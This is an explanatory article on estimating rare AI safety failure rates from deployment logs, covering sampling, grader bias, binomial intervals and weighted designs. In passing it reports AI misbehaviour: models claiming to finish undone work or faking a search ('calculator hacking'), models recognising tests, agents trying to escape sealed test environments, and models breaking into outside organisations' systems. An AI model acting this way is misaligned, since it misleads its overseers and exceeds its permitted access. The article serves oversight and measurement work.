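# Estimating AI safety failure rates from very large deployment logs

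## What does a failure rate from deployment logs measure?

A deployment log is the stored record of what users and a deployed AI system said and did. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a web browser) hold logs of millions to billions of conversations and agent runs. They use these logs to estimate how often their systems fail, for example by helping with a violent crime or claiming to have finished work that was never done. The failure rate, or prevalence, is the number of failures divided by a stated number of units. Twelve failures in 100,000 responses give a rate of 12 per 100,000, or 0.012%.

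A log consists of transcripts, one for each conversation or agent run. Each transcript is divided into turns, and a turn is one user message or one system response. The transcript of an agent run also includes the agent's tool calls and their results, and there can be hundreds of these in a single run. The raw log doesn't mark which responses are failures, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure and then search for it.

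### From transcript to published rate

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path for ChatGPT. The researchers work at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and their main aim was to forecast, before releasing a new model, how it would behave. To check the forecasts, they had to measure what the released models did in public use.

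The team started from written definitions of 20 categories of misbehaviour. "Violence" covers disallowed depictions of graphic violence or physical injury, while "violent wrongdoing" covers compliance with requests about violent harm or related crimes, so a response can fall under one definition and not the other. The unit of analysis was the assistant turn, meaning one response by the model. The team sampled uniformly, so every eligible turn had the same chance of selection. The sample for GPT-5.4 Thinking came to about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, and the samples for three earlier models came to about 200,000 each.

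No team can read 700,000 conversations, so the study used a grader, which is an AI model or classifier that labels all or part of a transcript as a failure or not. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and it labelled only the last response in each sampled conversation. The estimated failure rate is K/N, where K is the number of flagged turns and N is the number of turns sampled. For violence the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, or about 96 flagged turns if N was 700,000. Williams and colleagues showed the uncertainty in their estimates with error bars of one standard error (explained below) on their charts.

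Statisticians distinguish this estimate from the target quantity, which is the exact rate one wants to know. A full definition of the target specifies the failure, the unit, the population and the period, as in "the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses in ChatGPT between 12 and 26 March 2026 that contained disallowed depictions of violence". The sample came from a slightly narrower population. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and it excluded Temporary Chats, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from employees and outside developers, and every conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

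### Grader errors, bias and the standard error

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 sampled turns contain 20 true failures and the grader flags 16 of them. Its recall, the share of true failures that it flags, is 80%. Suppose it also flags 40 of the 99,980 harmless turns. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless turns that it wrongly flags, is 0.04%. Even with this low false positive rate, the grader flags 56 turns in all, so a company that publishes K/N will report 56 failures per 100,000 turns when the true rate is 20 per 100,000.

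The gap of 36 per 100,000 is bias, the difference between the truth and the average estimate from repeating the whole procedure many times. Variance is the mean squared distance of those estimates from their own average. If samples contain 56 flagged turns on average, three of them might contain 49, 61 and 55, and the variance of the counts is about 56. The standard error is the square root of the variance, here about 7.5. For a rate p from N independent turns, it equals √(p(1 − p)/N). A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 41 to 71 per 100,000. If one repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the average of the estimates.

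With a biased grader, the estimate approaches 56 failures per 100,000 turns instead of the true rate of 20. Increasing the sample from 100,000 turns to 10 million cuts the standard error tenfold, to 0.75 per 100,000, and narrows the confidence interval to between 54.5 and 57.5. The company then has a very precise estimate of how often the grader flags a turn, rather than of how often the model fails. Analysts can correct for the grader's errors if they know its recall and false positive rate well enough, but collecting more of the same logs does not remove the bias.

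By the same formula, the violence rate of 13.7 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% interval of about 11 to 16. This assumes that all 700,000 conversations entered the estimate and are independent, and it does not account for grader error.

### Messages or users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

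These two figures differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, whereas the message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators and also includes ideation. Two other pairs on the same page are easier to compare. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user share is seven times the message share in the first pair and five times in the second.

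The ratio of the user rate to the message rate depends on how many users wrote the messages that show the sign in question. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages in a week, and 50 of the 100,000 messages show the sign. The message rate is 0.05% regardless of who wrote them, but the user rate is 0.1% if one person wrote all 50 and 5% if 50 people wrote one each.

If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, the message share equals the user share multiplied by k/m, where k is the average number of flagged messages per affected user and m is the average number of messages per user. For emotional attachment, the published figures give a k/m of one fifth. An affected user would then send ten flagged messages a week if the average user sends 50 messages a week, and two if the average user sends ten. OpenAI gave no figure for messages per user, so readers cannot calculate k. Rounding adds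 more uncertainty. A published 0.01% can stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the sevenfold ratio of user share to message share for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from about four to fifteen.

The share of users also depends on the length of the period. If the same people show signs of suicidal intent every week, the monthly share stays at about 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it approaches 0.6% over four weeks. The share of messages doesn't depend on the length of the period as long as behaviour stays the same.

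Multiplying a share by the number of users gives a number of people only if it is a share of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* correctly multiplied 0.15%, a share of users, by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. Multiplying the 0.05% by 800 million would be meaningless, because it is a share of messages. Adding the user shares for suicide, psychosis and attachment would count some people more than once, since some users show signs of more than one.

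OpenAI called the figures its current best estimates and warned that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. When events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a good deal. OpenAI published no confidence intervals. It concedes in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of such conversations. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

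These percentages measure the share of conversations in which a user shows signs of distress, not the share in which the model fails. ChatGPT may have responded well in most of these conversations. For the model's failures, OpenAI published only relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so without the starting rate nobody outside the company can say how many poor answers remain.

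### Ordinary use and deliberately hard tests

Much of the safety data that developers publish comes from test prompts chosen because they are hard, rather than from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day as the prevalence figures, reports that the share of responses free of disallowed content on a mental health test rose from 27.3% to 92.6% with the update. The earlier score does not mean that ChatGPT had been failing nearly three quarters of distressed users, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Failures on the test fell by 90%, while OpenAI estimated that failures in challenging mental health conversations in production fell by 65%, under a somewhat different standard for a bad answer.

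Williams and colleagues list production rates beside results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, so readers can compare the two directly. The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for five of the nine categories they compared.

| Category | Failures per 100,000 turns in production | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11.4 → 13.7 | 9.1% → 16.9% |
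| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 3.9% → 6.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 → 11.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts is more than 1,200 times its production rate for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content, so no fixed factor can convert one rate into the other. Violence failures are more common than sexual content failures on the hard prompts but eight times rarer in production. For violent wrongdoing, the production rate fell while the rate on the hard prompts rose. For non-violent wrongdoing, a rate of zero on the hard prompts coincided with 11.4 failures per 100,000 in production. Across all 27 comparisons between successive models, the two rates moved in the same direction in 16, and three of the other 11 were ties at zero on the hard prompts.

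A production rate depends on how often a kind of request arrives and how often the model fails on it. If one turn in 1,000 resembles the hard prompts, and the model fails on 15% of those and on nothing else, the production rate is 15 per 100,000 turns. If such requests become half as common, the production rate halves but the test score doesn't change. The test score depends heavily on the exact prompts in the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 rewordings of harmful queries and found that rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

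Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional test suites as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations.

Hard tests can find severe failures that are too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its traffic-based method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages, and a severe failure can be much rarer than that and still matter. But a failure rate on a hard test doesn't measure how often the failure happens in deployment. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policy in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated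 conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. The remaining 1% is a share of responses in a simulation, so it would be wrong to apply it to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

### Counts without a denominator

In late September 2026, *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This figure was a count, not a rate. It combined incidents from internal testing and real-world use, and included both successful and unsuccessful attempts to get round safeguards. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mother Jones retold the story as one about internal safety testing and left out the real-world use.

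The failure rate implied by the count depends on the number of runs. Mills noted that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Thirty thousand incidents would be a failure rate of 10% in 300,000 runs but 0.1% in 30 million. The same article also cites a rate, reporting that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs, but those runs were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved any other way. Neither the count nor the 1.5% rate measures how often an agent tries to escape when customers use it.

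A count of failures also grows with the effort put into searching for them. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that its review of about 50 petabytes of data would take months. This count uses yet another unit, the organisation, which may correspond to one run or many.

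A failure rate depends on the choice of denominator. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. This is a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. CyberScoop reported that the three incidents involved six runs, so the rate of affected runs is 4.3 per 100,000. By September the company had found a fourth incident in a much wider search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July incident rate. The rate fell this much because the denominator grew, not because the models became safer. The smaller denominator is the relevant one for studying what Claude does when a test environment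 leaks, though a break-in at a real company calls for a response however rare it is.

### Four sources of error

A rate with a definition, a unit and a denominator can still be wrong in four ways. The first is sampling error, which arises because the analyst looks at only some of the turns. It shrinks as the sample grows, and it is the only one of the four errors that the usual standard error covers.

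Labelling error arises when the grader misses failures or flags harmless turns, or when people can reasonably disagree about how the definition of a failure applies. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there was no single right answer for a grader to reproduce.

Errors can occur in aggregating the labels or calculating the published rate. Suppose one hour of a log has 10 failures in a million turns and another has 10 in 10,000. The average of the two hourly rates is 50.5 per 100,000 turns, but the rate for both hours together is about 2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues found that, because of a copying mistake, they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns when it was 267.7. With a sample of about 200,000 turns, the standard error of that rate is about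 12 per 100,000, so the mistake was about 16 times the standard error.

Missing records are the last source. A company may delete conversations, never store them, or lack permission to analyse them, so the rate covers only the conversations it can analyse. If a model misbehaves mainly when users upload documents, a sample without file attachments will give a low failure rate with a narrow confidence interval, whether it contains 700,000 conversations or 700 million.

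## How many transcripts must be labelled to measure a rare failure?

The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the sample contains. In a simple random sample of N labelled transcripts, the estimate of a failure rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is close to √(p/N) when failures are rare. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures, so a sample with K failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√K, which is 20% for 25 failures and 10% for 100.

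A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so its relative margin is 1.96/√K, where K is the number of failures found. A 20% margin requires K to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. If one transcript in 10,000 is a failure, finding 96 takes about 960,000 labelled transcripts. McGrath and Burke (2021) tabulated such sample sizes in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* and arrived at the same figure. They recommend planning for a relative margin between 10% and 50%, because a narrower interval needs more labels than most studies can justify and a wider one is too imprecise to be useful.

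| Margin at 95% confidence | Failures needed | Transcripts at 1 in 1,000 | Transcripts at 1 in 10,000 | Transcripts at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 384 | 380,000 | 3.8 million | 38 million |
| ±20% | 96 | 96,000 | 960,000 | 9.6 million |
| ±30% | 43 | 43,000 | 430,000 | 4.3 million |
| ±50% | 15 | 15,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

The size of the log hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A sample of 960,000 transcripts gives practically the same margin of error whether the log holds 100 million or 10 billion. Even in a log of 10 million, where the sample is almost a tenth of all transcripts, the margin of error is only 5% smaller.

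One sample can therefore measure common failures well and rare ones badly. In the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000 turns, the rate for sexual content is 110.2 per 100,000, or about 770 flagged turns, which gives a margin of 7%. Williams and colleagues also report a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe assistance with self-harm, or about 26 flagged turns, which gives a margin of 38%. The rise in extremism from 0.8 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 4.6 in GPT-5.4 is based on about two flagged turns for the first model and about 32 for the second. These counts make a real increase likely, but a 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from less than 2 to several tens.

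Comparing two periods takes more labels than measuring one, because both estimates contain sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the failure rate, an analyst needs to find more than 400 failures in the first period. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a failure, that means labelling over four million transcripts in each period.

The calculation also requires a guess at the failure rate before it has been measured. McGrath and Burke suggest that an order-of-magnitude estimate from past experience or from experts can be enough. An analyst can also keep labelling until the sample contains a chosen number of failures, such as 96. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) analyses this procedure alongside samples of fixed size. The relative margin is again about 1.96/√K, which is known in advance because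 the analyst chooses K, but the number of labels required depends on the unknown failure rate. Reaching 96 failures takes about 96,000 labels at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 9.6 million at 1 in 100,000.

### Intervals for a handful of failures, or none

The normal interval used so far treats the estimate as if it followed a normal distribution, which works well with 96 failures but badly with three. McGrath and Burke give the example of a sample of 600, the size a pollster might choose for a margin of four percentage points. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the nominal 95% interval contains it only 5.8% of the time, because about 94% of such samples contain no failures. In those samples, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero.

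With a few failures, the problem is milder but has the same source. The analyst estimates the rate and its standard error from the same count, so a sample that happens to contain few failures gives both a low estimate and a short interval. Suppose five failures are expected. A sample with two gives an interval of 2 ± 2.8, which ends just below five. Intervals from samples with zero, one or two failures all miss the true value, as do those from samples with 12 or more. The interval contains the true value about 87% of the time, and nearly all of the misses understate the failure rate.

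Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal interval's reliability changes erratically with sample size. At a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time in samples of 591, but only 79.2% of the time in samples of 592. When a sample of N has exactly one failure, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/N, which falls below 0.5% once N passes 591. The interval then excludes the true rate for every sample with one failure, and about 15% of samples have exactly one. Brown and colleagues also showed that the interval may contain the true rate only 87% of the time even when at least five failures are expected, a condition many textbooks treat as sufficient for using it.

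Normal intervals can be unreliable even for a large log if it contains very few failures, such as two in 700,000 turns. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions, with systems' true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that normal intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. When failures are rare, the intervals can contain the true rate much less often.

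Three other intervals are in common use. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from p itself instead of from the sample. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p̂ = K/N, its limits are

(K + z²/2)/(N + z²) ± (z√N/(N + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4N)).

For rare failures this simplifies to K + 1.92 ± 1.96√(K + 0.96), all divided by N.

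The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. For K observed failures, its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of K or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of K or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which represents very little knowledge about the rate. After K failures in N transcripts, the distribution becomes Beta(K + ½, N − K + ½), and the interval leaves out 2.5% of its probability at each end. When K is zero, the lower limit is set to zero.

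The table gives all four intervals for a sample of 100,000 transcripts, in failures per 100,000.

| Failures found | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |
| 96 | 77 to 115 | 79 to 117 | 78 to 117 | 78 to 117 |

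Statisticians disagree about which confidence interval to use when there are few failures, but with 96 failures the choice makes almost no difference. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which tested intervals on simulated and real AI evaluation data, also ranks Wilson and Jeffreys highly for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Clopper-Pearson was the only one of three recommended intervals whose coverage never fell below 95%, and it was slightly wider than the others. Bai and Lam, who studied rare events, warn that the Wilson interval does not always reach its stated confidence level, whereas Clopper-Pearson does.

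The Wilson interval's lower limit can be too high. With one failure in the sample, it is 0.1765/N. If the true rate is just under that, the interval misses it whenever the sample contains a failure, and Brown and colleagues calculate that the interval then contains the truth only 83.8% of the time. They also judged the Jeffreys upper limit after zero failures too low and proposed replacing it with the Clopper-Pearson limit, which raises it from 2.5 to 3.7 in the table. Wilson is therefore adequate for routine monitoring, but a developer who claims that a severe failure is rarer than some limit should use Clopper-Pearson. Its guarantee requires a larger planned sample. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of 40%, McGrath and Burke's table gives 340,000 transcripts for Clopper-Pearson and 250,000 for Wilson.

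If a sample of N independent transcripts contains no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below 3/N. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which equals 5% when Np is 3.0. For 700,000 turns without a failure, the limit is 0.43 per 100,000, or one in 233,000. For a sample of 100,000, the rule gives 3.0 per 100,000, which is lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.7 in the table because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. To show that a rate is below one in 10 million, a developer would need 30 million transcripts without a failure, and some dangerous failures are too rare to measure with any log sample.

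Some published rates are slightly above zero even though no failures were found. Williams and colleagues wanted to compare rates as ratios, which don't work when a rate is zero, so they used (K + ½)/(N + 1), the mean of the Jeffreys distribution. For zero failures in 200,000 turns, this gives 0.25 per 100,000, a figure that depends only on the formula and the sample size.

### OpenAI's detection threshold for unknown failures

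So far the failure has had a written definition, but a new model can also misbehave in ways nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues searched for these in GPT-5.4's production conversations with an automated audit. Before inspecting the data, they calculated how common an unknown type of misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to almost certainly find it.

The paper assumes that the audit finds every type of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. An average of ten occurrences per sample is not enough to rely on, because such a type would, by chance, occur nine times or fewer in about 46% of samples. That share falls to 7% with an average of 15 occurrences and 0.5% with an average of 20.

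The team allowed for up to ten unknown types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so each type may have a 0.5% chance of falling short. The threshold θ is the smallest rate that satisfies

P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05/10.

The solution is Nθ ≈ 20. With about 700,000 sampled items, θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 turns (one in 35,000).

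Assuming 100 types instead of ten raises the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000. Sample size matters much more. With the 200,000 conversations available for each earlier model, the threshold would have been 10 per 100,000. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the limit of its method. A type that rare would appear only three or four times in the larger sample, too few to guarantee that the audit would find it under the published assumption.

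The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. If its assumptions hold, this rules out new types at or above 2.9 per 100,000 turns. A type at 2.8 per 100,000 could still exist, and it would occur 28,000 times in a billion turns.

The assumption that the audit finds every type with ten occurrences is the weakest part of the argument. The audit has to pick out ten unusual responses among 700,000 and group them together, without a definition of the type. If it detected each occurrence only half the time and still needed ten detections, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000, and if it detected one in ten, the threshold would be 29 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, in which it would have caught "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues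 describe this as limited evidence from one relatively prevalent behaviour. A developer could test the assumption by planting ten examples of an invented misbehaviour in the sample and checking whether the audit reports it.

### Sampling suspicious records more heavily

In a simple random sample of 960,000 transcripts with 96 failures, more than 99.9% of the labels go to harmless transcripts. Developers often have an easily obtained signal of where failures are more likely, such as a fast classifier's score or a user's complaint. They can label more of the suspicious transcripts and correct for the oversampling when they estimate the failure rate.

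In stratified sampling, the analyst divides the log into groups called strata, samples each one separately, and averages their failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the log. Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of labels among the strata so that the combined estimate has the smallest variance. Stratum h receives labels in proportion to N_h·√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is its size and p_h its failure rate. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if it is hard to predict which of its transcripts are failures.

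In an invented log of 100 million transcripts, 10,000 are failures, a rate of 1 in 10,000. A classifier marks one million transcripts as suspicious, including 8,000 of the failures, and the other 2,000 are among the remaining 99 million. Neyman allocation gives 17% of the labels to the suspicious stratum, which is only 1% of the log. A 20% margin of error then takes about 274,000 labels instead of 960,000.

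The failures that the classifier misses limit the saving. About 228,000 of the labels go to the ordinary stratum and yield only about five failures, yet this stratum accounts for five-sixths of the variance. An analyst who skipped this stratum and labelled only suspicious transcripts could find at most 8,000 of the 10,000 failures, and would estimate a rate of 8 per 100,000 instead of 10 however many they labelled.

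Neyman allocation requires the failure rate of each stratum in advance, so analysts guess it from a pilot sample or last month's rates. A bad guess widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, as long as every stratum gets some labels.

Strata are coarse, but a classifier's score can set a separate selection probability for each transcript. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal design would draw only failures, which would require knowing the labels beforehand. A score can stand in for the labels, but it may be badly calibrated. The paper therefore uses strata to protect against bad scores and selects by score within each stratum for efficiency.

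### Weights and effective sample size

Whatever the design, the analyst has to correct for unequal selection probabilities. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does this for samples drawn without replacement, in which no transcript can appear twice. It weights each sampled failure by 1/π, where π is the transcript's inclusion probability, and sums the weights to estimate the number of failures in the whole log. A failure with an inclusion probability of 1 in 100 counts 100 times when it is sampled, so on average it counts once. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator makes the same correction for sampling with replacement, in which a transcript can be drawn more than once. If transcript j is a failure and has probability p_j of being selected on each of m draws, it adds 1/(m·p_j) to the estimate each time it is drawn.

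Every record therefore needs a nonzero inclusion probability, because weighting cannot correct for a failure that can never enter the sample. A very small probability is valid, but it makes the estimate vary widely from sample to sample, since the failure is almost always absent and gets a very large weight when it does appear.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 suspicious transcripts and 90,000 ordinary ones. An analyst labels 500 of the suspicious transcripts (1 in 20) and finds ten failures, then labels 900 of the ordinary ones (1 in 100) and finds one. Each failure in the suspicious group counts as 20 and the one in the ordinary group counts as 100, which gives an estimated 300 failures in the log, a rate of 0.3%. Dividing the 11 failures by the 1,400 labels would give 0.79%, more than twice as much, because suspicious transcripts are overrepresented in the sample.

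The single ordinary failure contributes a third of the estimate. If the grader flagged it by mistake, the estimate falls to 0.2%. With one more like it in the sample, the estimate would be 0.4%.

The statistician Leslie Kish proposed an effective sample size to measure how much precision is lost to unequal weights. It is (Σw)²/Σw², the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 100,000² divided by (500 × 20² + 900 × 100²), or about 1,090, so by this measure the 1,400 labels give only as much precision as about 1,090 labels from a simple random sample.

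Yet the weighted sample is more precise than a simple random sample of 1,400. Its estimate has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 2,150 labels to match that. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the true effective sample size when failures are unrelated to them, but this design oversamples the group with more failures. Kish's figure is a useful warning when a few weights are very large, but it does not measure the precision of a failure rate.

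### Pinterest's daily measurements

The fullest published account of such a system comes from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that had run every day for over a year. It measures the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. An AI model labels the sampled items, and the next section covers the team's analysis of the model's errors.

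Each piece of content j receives the sampling weight

w_j = C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is its number of views that day and s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk influence the draw. With both at zero, every item has the same chance, and in production both are 1. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero for every item that anyone viewed. Items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample.

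The system uses the risk score only to choose which items to draw, never as a label. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator divides by the draw probabilities, so a bad score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. In a simulation with increasingly poor scores, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate while the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. Kish's effective sample size barely changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the loss of precision. For this reason, Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

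An analyst can use one daily sample to estimate violation rates for many subgroups. For each sampled item, the system stores how many views came from each country, each part of the site and so on, so the same labels can later give the rate for, say, search results in one country. Small subgroups still have wide intervals, because the relative error is about 1/√K, where K is the number of violations found in that subgroup.

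In production, weighting by risk score as well as views multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. If precision grew with the square root of the number of violations, intervals would be 2.4 to 3.4 times narrower. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the violations in a weighted sample don't all count equally. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the precision of its published figures. Dobi and colleagues say that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are typically enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5.0% to 6.5%, if the errors on different days are independent.

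They also published a simulation that shows how weighting can go too far. It used 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them violations, with 10,000 draws in each of 500 trials. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but Kish's effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of draws. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and more than 1.5 times as wide as with no risk scores.

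This happens because some violations receive low risk scores. With γ = 1, an item with a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely to be drawn as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.1. With γ = 4, it is 6,561 times as likely. If the low-scoring item is a violation and is drawn, it then counts 6,561 times as much as the high-scoring one, so a handful of these can dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues advise testing γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days and then using the smallest value that produces enough violations.

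Pinterest's system measures content on its platform, where one label on an image can cover millions of views. A transcript usually records one user's conversation, so the formula for a failure rate per transcript doesn't need a view count. For a rate per turn, the number of turns in the transcript could replace the view count if the grader counts the failures in every turn. The rest of the method applies directly, including the floor on selection probabilities, the stored weights and the use of one sample for many subgroups. The gain of 6 to 11 times does not carry over, because it depends on how well Pinterest's scores predict violations of its own policies.

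Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly and suggest stratified sampling for studying rarer failures in future. Stratified sampling is worse at finding unknown failures, because no classifier has been trained to flag them. In the log of 100 million transcripts described above, the stratified design puts about 228,000 labels on ordinary transcripts, while a uniform sample of 960,000 would put about 950,000 there. By OpenAI's formula, the detection threshold for a new type of failure among ordinary transcripts would rise from 2.1 to 8.8 per 100,000. A developer who wants to both measure known failures and discover new ones therefore has to label enough transcripts that look harmless.

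## What happens to the rate when the grader makes mistakes?

A grader's mistakes shift the measured failure rate by an amount that analysts can calculate. Let p be the true failure rate, r the grader's recall and f its false positive rate. Failures make up a share p of the log, and the grader flags a share r of them. Harmless transcripts make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader flags a share f of those. The measured rate q is therefore

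q = r·p + f·(1 − p).

Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A million transcripts then contain 1,000 failures, and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts. The measured rate is 1,899 per million, or 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged transcripts are harmless.

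The relative bias is f/p − (1 − r + f). Low recall can reduce the measured rate by at most 100%, but f/p grows without limit as failures become rarer. With the same grader and a true rate of 0.01%, the measured rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate. False positives and missed failures cancel out at a true rate of about 1%, and above that the measured rate is too low.

False positives also make improvements look smaller. If the true rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate falls by only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%. Even if the system stopped failing, the measured rate would still be 0.1%.

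The measured rate can't fall below the false positive rate f, so a very low measured rate is evidence that f is also very low. GPT-5.4's measured rate for unsafe assistance with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 turns, so the grader's false positive rate in that category can't be much higher. But it could be close to that figure, in which case nearly all the flagged turns would be harmless. Williams and colleagues validated their graders, but note that the graders may be imperfect and that the reported rates describe the graders' output.

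### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (q̂ − f̂)/(r̂ − f̂).

The hats mark estimates. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) gives back the true rate of 0.1%.

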